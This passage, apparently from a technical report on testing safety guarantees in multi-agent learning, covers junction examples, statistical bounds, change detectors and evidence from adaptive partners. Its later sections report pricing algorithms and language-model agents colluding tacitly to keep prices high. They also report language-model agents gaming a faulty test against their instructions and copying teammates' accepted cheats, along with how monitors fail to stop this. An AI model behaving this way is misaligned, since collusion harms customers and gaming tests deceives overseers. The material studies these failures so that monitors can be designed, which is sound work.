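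A common test trains an agent and then runs it against partners with fixed policies. At the junction, this would miss the failure in which both vehicles raise their entry rates from 0.2 to 0.5 at once. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) pairs each agent's policy from before and after training with both versions of its partner's. The paper measures reward, but the same comparison works for the chance of conflict:

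| | Second vehicle before (0.2) | Second vehicle after (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First vehicle before (0.2) | $J_{00}=0.04$ | $J_{01}=0.10$ |
| First vehicle after (0.5) | $J_{10}=0.10$ | $J_{11}=0.25$ |

Each new policy meets the limit of 0.10 against the other vehicle's old policy. The total change splits into three parts:

$$J_{11}-J_{00}=(J_{10}-J_{00})+(J_{01}-J_{00})+(J_{11}-J_{10}-J_{01}+J_{00}).$$

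Here that is $0.21=0.06+0.06+0.09$. The 0.09 appears only when both vehicles change, so a test that updates one of them can't detect it.

The four cells cover only the start and end of training. To find violations in between, the designers should let every partner keep learning throughout the test and regularly save all the policies together.

Many benchmarks don't include partners that respond to the agent's learning. *MEAL* (2025) gives an agent eight partners in sequence, but holds each one fixed while the agent trains with it for 100 million steps. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) replaces the partner halfway through an episode, which tests how the agent handles sudden change. Whether the partners adapt can affect which method scores best. The agents in *ConventionPlay* (2026) earned 10% to 50% more than those trained by other methods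 when partners adapted, but up to 5% less when partners kept to a fixed convention.

The partners should also learn in different ways. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms by how they treat other agents: some ignore them, some forget old data, some prepare responses to known types, some learn a model of each opponent, and some reason about how the opponent models them. A test could include a partner from each group, and some of these partners should be ones the designers never used in training. New partners of a familiar kind are an easier test. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), agents did moderately better with unfamiliar partners trained by reinforcement learning than with partners that followed hand-written rules.

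The designers should train one partner against the finished system and reward it for the system's violations. If its behavior is unrestricted, this partner may find only obvious attacks, such as entering the junction every time. In a cooperative task, it may sabotage its own part of the work. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a method that finds weaknesses in trained policies without this self-sabotage.

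Training two attackers helps test a guarantee that rests on an assumption. The first must obey the assumption, for example by never raising $q$ by more than 0.05 per episode. If it still causes a violation, the proof or the code contains an error. The second need not obey the assumption, and shows how much harm follows if the assumption is false.

### What to measure

One episode is too little to estimate a policy's conflict rate, so the designers have to replay each saved copy many times with learning switched off. At a conflict rate of 0.10, a thousand replays give a standard error of about 0.009. If 200 saved copies all have a true rate exactly at a limit of 0.10, the highest estimate will probably still be near 0.13 by chance. The designers should therefore rerun the copy with the highest estimate, using fresh random draws, before they report its conflict rate.

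A useful test report gives the average cost, the cost of the worst iterate, and the longest run of episodes above the limit. In the earlier example where the second vehicle suddenly starts entering every time, the average over a million episodes hardly changes, but the worst iterate has a 0.38 chance of conflict and the violation lasts about 920 episodes.

### What zero failures can prove

If each run fails with probability $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 with $n=300$ gives

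$$r=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.01.$$

If 300 runs produce no violations, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. A single violation would raise that bound to about 1.6%. The designers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to support a limit of one failure in 10,000 runs.

Independent trials are hard to get with learners because episodes from one training run share the same agents. An estimate of how often training produces an unsafe team should therefore count each training run once. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues saw no collisions in 8,000 episodes, but they used only ten random seeds, and ten successes leave a failure rate of up to 26% possible. Likewise, even if ten test partners are a random sample of those in use, success with all ten doesn't rule out failure with a quarter of the rest.

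The bound also covers only the partners in the test. If 5% of vehicles on the road use a learning rule that the test left out, and those vehicles always cause a violation, the overall failure rate could be almost 6% despite 300 clean runs. The rate could also rise later if the tested partners learned something new.

### Detecting a change

In use, it is better to monitor the assumption than to wait for harm. At the junction, the first vehicle can see whether the second one enters in every episode, whereas conflicts are rarer. A standard method for detecting change, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running score:

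$$S_k=\max\{0,\;S_{k-1}+\ell_k\}.$$

For a change from $q=0.2$ to $q=0.6$, $\ell_k$ is $\ln(0.6/0.2)=1.10$ if the second vehicle enters and $\ln(0.4/0.8)=-0.69$ if it waits. The score keeps falling back to zero at the old rate but rises by an average of 0.38 per episode at the new one. The designers choose $A$, and the alarm sounds when the score reaches $\ln A$. False alarms are at least $A$ episodes apart on average, and the average delay after a real change is about $\ln A/0.38$ episodes.

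After an alarm, the first vehicle switches to the worst-case fallback of entering with probability 0.10, which needs no model of the second. The table assumes that it had been entering with probability 0.5 and that each fallback lasts 100 episodes:

| $A$ | Average delay | Expected conflicts during the delay | Conflicts the limit allows in that time | Time lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
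| 100 | 12 episodes | 3.6 | 1.2 | Up to 50% |
| 10,000 | 24 episodes | 7.2 | 2.4 | Up to 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 36 episodes | 10.9 | 3.6 | Up to 0.01% |

Small changes can do more harm than large ones because they take longer to detect. If $q$ rises only to 0.25, the chance of conflict is 0.125. The detector above would usually miss this change because its score still falls on average. A detector tuned to 0.25 with $A=10{,}000$ needs about 1,250 episodes to detect it, and over that time the expected number of conflicts exceeds the limit by 31, compared with about five for the jump to 0.6.

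The remedy is to leave some slack. If the first vehicle enters with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, it stays within the limit until $q$ passes 0.25. Changes just above that level are still slow to detect, but each episode then exceeds the limit only slightly. A detector tuned to the new rate, whatever it is, would raise an alarm after at most about seven excess conflicts.

Repeatedly returning from the fallback can also keep the average chance of conflict above the limit. Suppose the second vehicle enters every time and $A=10{,}000$. Each time the first vehicle goes back to $p=0.5$, the alarm takes nine episodes to sound, with 4.5 expected conflicts. The next 100 episodes of fallback add ten more, so the average chance of conflict is 0.133 for as long as this cycle continues. If the fallback doubles in length after each alarm, there are seven alarms in 10,000 episodes, and the average exceeds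 the limit by only 0.0025. The chance of conflict still exceeds the limit on each iterate during the nine episodes before each alarm.

Designers should also test the monitor by introducing changes of known size and counting the alarms. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* showed with MASTER that a good regret bound is no substitute for this test.

### What adaptive methods promise

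Some learning methods adapt to change instead of switching to a fallback. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) compares 11 such methods that are also designed for safety. The most cautious methods keep the agent in situations where its old data still apply, which fails if the change affects every situation. Others update as new data arrive, identify which of several conditions now holds, or predict the next condition.

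Nine of the 11 methods give only soft guarantees, which allow some violations. Of the remaining two, one uses a shield and the other masks unsafe actions. Both need safety information in advance, such as a list of unsafe states for each new task. Most of the 11 methods also assume that conditions change smoothly, so their theory doesn't cover a sudden change in a partner's behavior.

Tomashevskiy argues that the time an agent takes to adjust should have a safety limit, but knows of no work that sets one. At the junction, such a limit matters because harm accumulates with every episode of delay. Tomashevskiy's survey considers only a single learner, so its conclusions don't cover partners that adapt in response to the learner.

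A method can also detect change well by one measure without limiting violations. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Jin and Lavaei, 2022) presents a detector that doesn't need to know the variation budget, for agents that care about risk as well as average reward. Its bound on dynamic regret contains a factor of $e^{|\beta|H}$, where $\beta$ sets the attitude to risk and $H$ is the episode length. With $|\beta|=1$ and ten steps, that factor is about 22,000.

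### Evidence from pricing algorithms

Pricing offers some of the best evidence on how learners affect one another. Each seller's algorithm optimizes for that seller's profit, and the harm falls on customers, whose losses are not part of the algorithm's objective.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated Q-learning algorithms setting prices against each other, with 1,000 sessions per setting. No theorem guaranteed that the algorithms would settle. The researchers declared convergence once neither seller's preferred action in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions met this criterion, after an average of 850,000 periods for the setting at the midpoint of the range tested.

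In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, pricing algorithms earned profits 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Without instruction or communication, the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts for a while and then return to high prices. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, about 36% of sessions ended in price cycles instead of constant prices. Testing the algorithms against a rival with a fixed competitive price would not have revealed the high pricing, because the best reply to that rival is the competitive price.

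Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, such as faster reactions to competitors. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, put the rise in margins after adoption at about 15%. Stations without local competitors saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40%.

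In the 2021 working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. A six-month trial, or a trial at one station, could easily have missed the effect. The researchers couldn't tell what the algorithms had learned, since they inferred even the software's presence from prices. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test suspect algorithms in simulation beforehand and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high.

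Newer experiments vary the partner. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two language-model agents with long-term goals set prices 22% above the competitive level. When one of them faced a Q-learner instead, prices were 2% above that level if the Q-learner's policy was frozen and 8% above if it kept adapting. Three language-model agents set prices 36% above the competitive level, but five set them only 3% above. Testing only with a frozen partner or only with two agents would have missed the worst case.

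*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, October 2026) studies markets where sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest seller wins all the customers. Most standard learners eventually reached competitive prices, but this took a median of 600,000 periods in markets where no learner used rivals' prices. Language-model agents that chose one price per period from a raw history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high when they faced each other. Those that saw summaries and issued a probability distribution over prices every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices.

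Auditing the model and its prompt would therefore not be enough. A guarantee has to specify what information each agent receives and how often it acts, and testers have to include competitors with different set-ups.

### Evidence from language-model agents

Agents can also change one another's behaviour without any weight updates. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

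Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected the code. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and responses varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. By the earlier formula, 84 runs without cheating put an upper bound of about 3.5% on its cheating rate for problems and records like those in the test.

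Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of this gap may come from problems that tempted neighbouring agents alike, since the experiment fixed only the planted agents' behaviour. When the agents moved to a second problem, none cheated.

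Because their weights were fixed, these agents were reacting rather than learning. A proof could therefore treat their policies as constant if it included the shared record in the state. But testing each agent alone covers only states with an empty record, so the low failure rate in those tests is almost no evidence of how a team will behave after one cheat has succeeded.

The experiments also show that a late alarm may achieve little. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. A monitor for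 such a team should therefore check work before it enters the shared record. Vaid left open whether deleting a rejected cheat would stop it from spreading.
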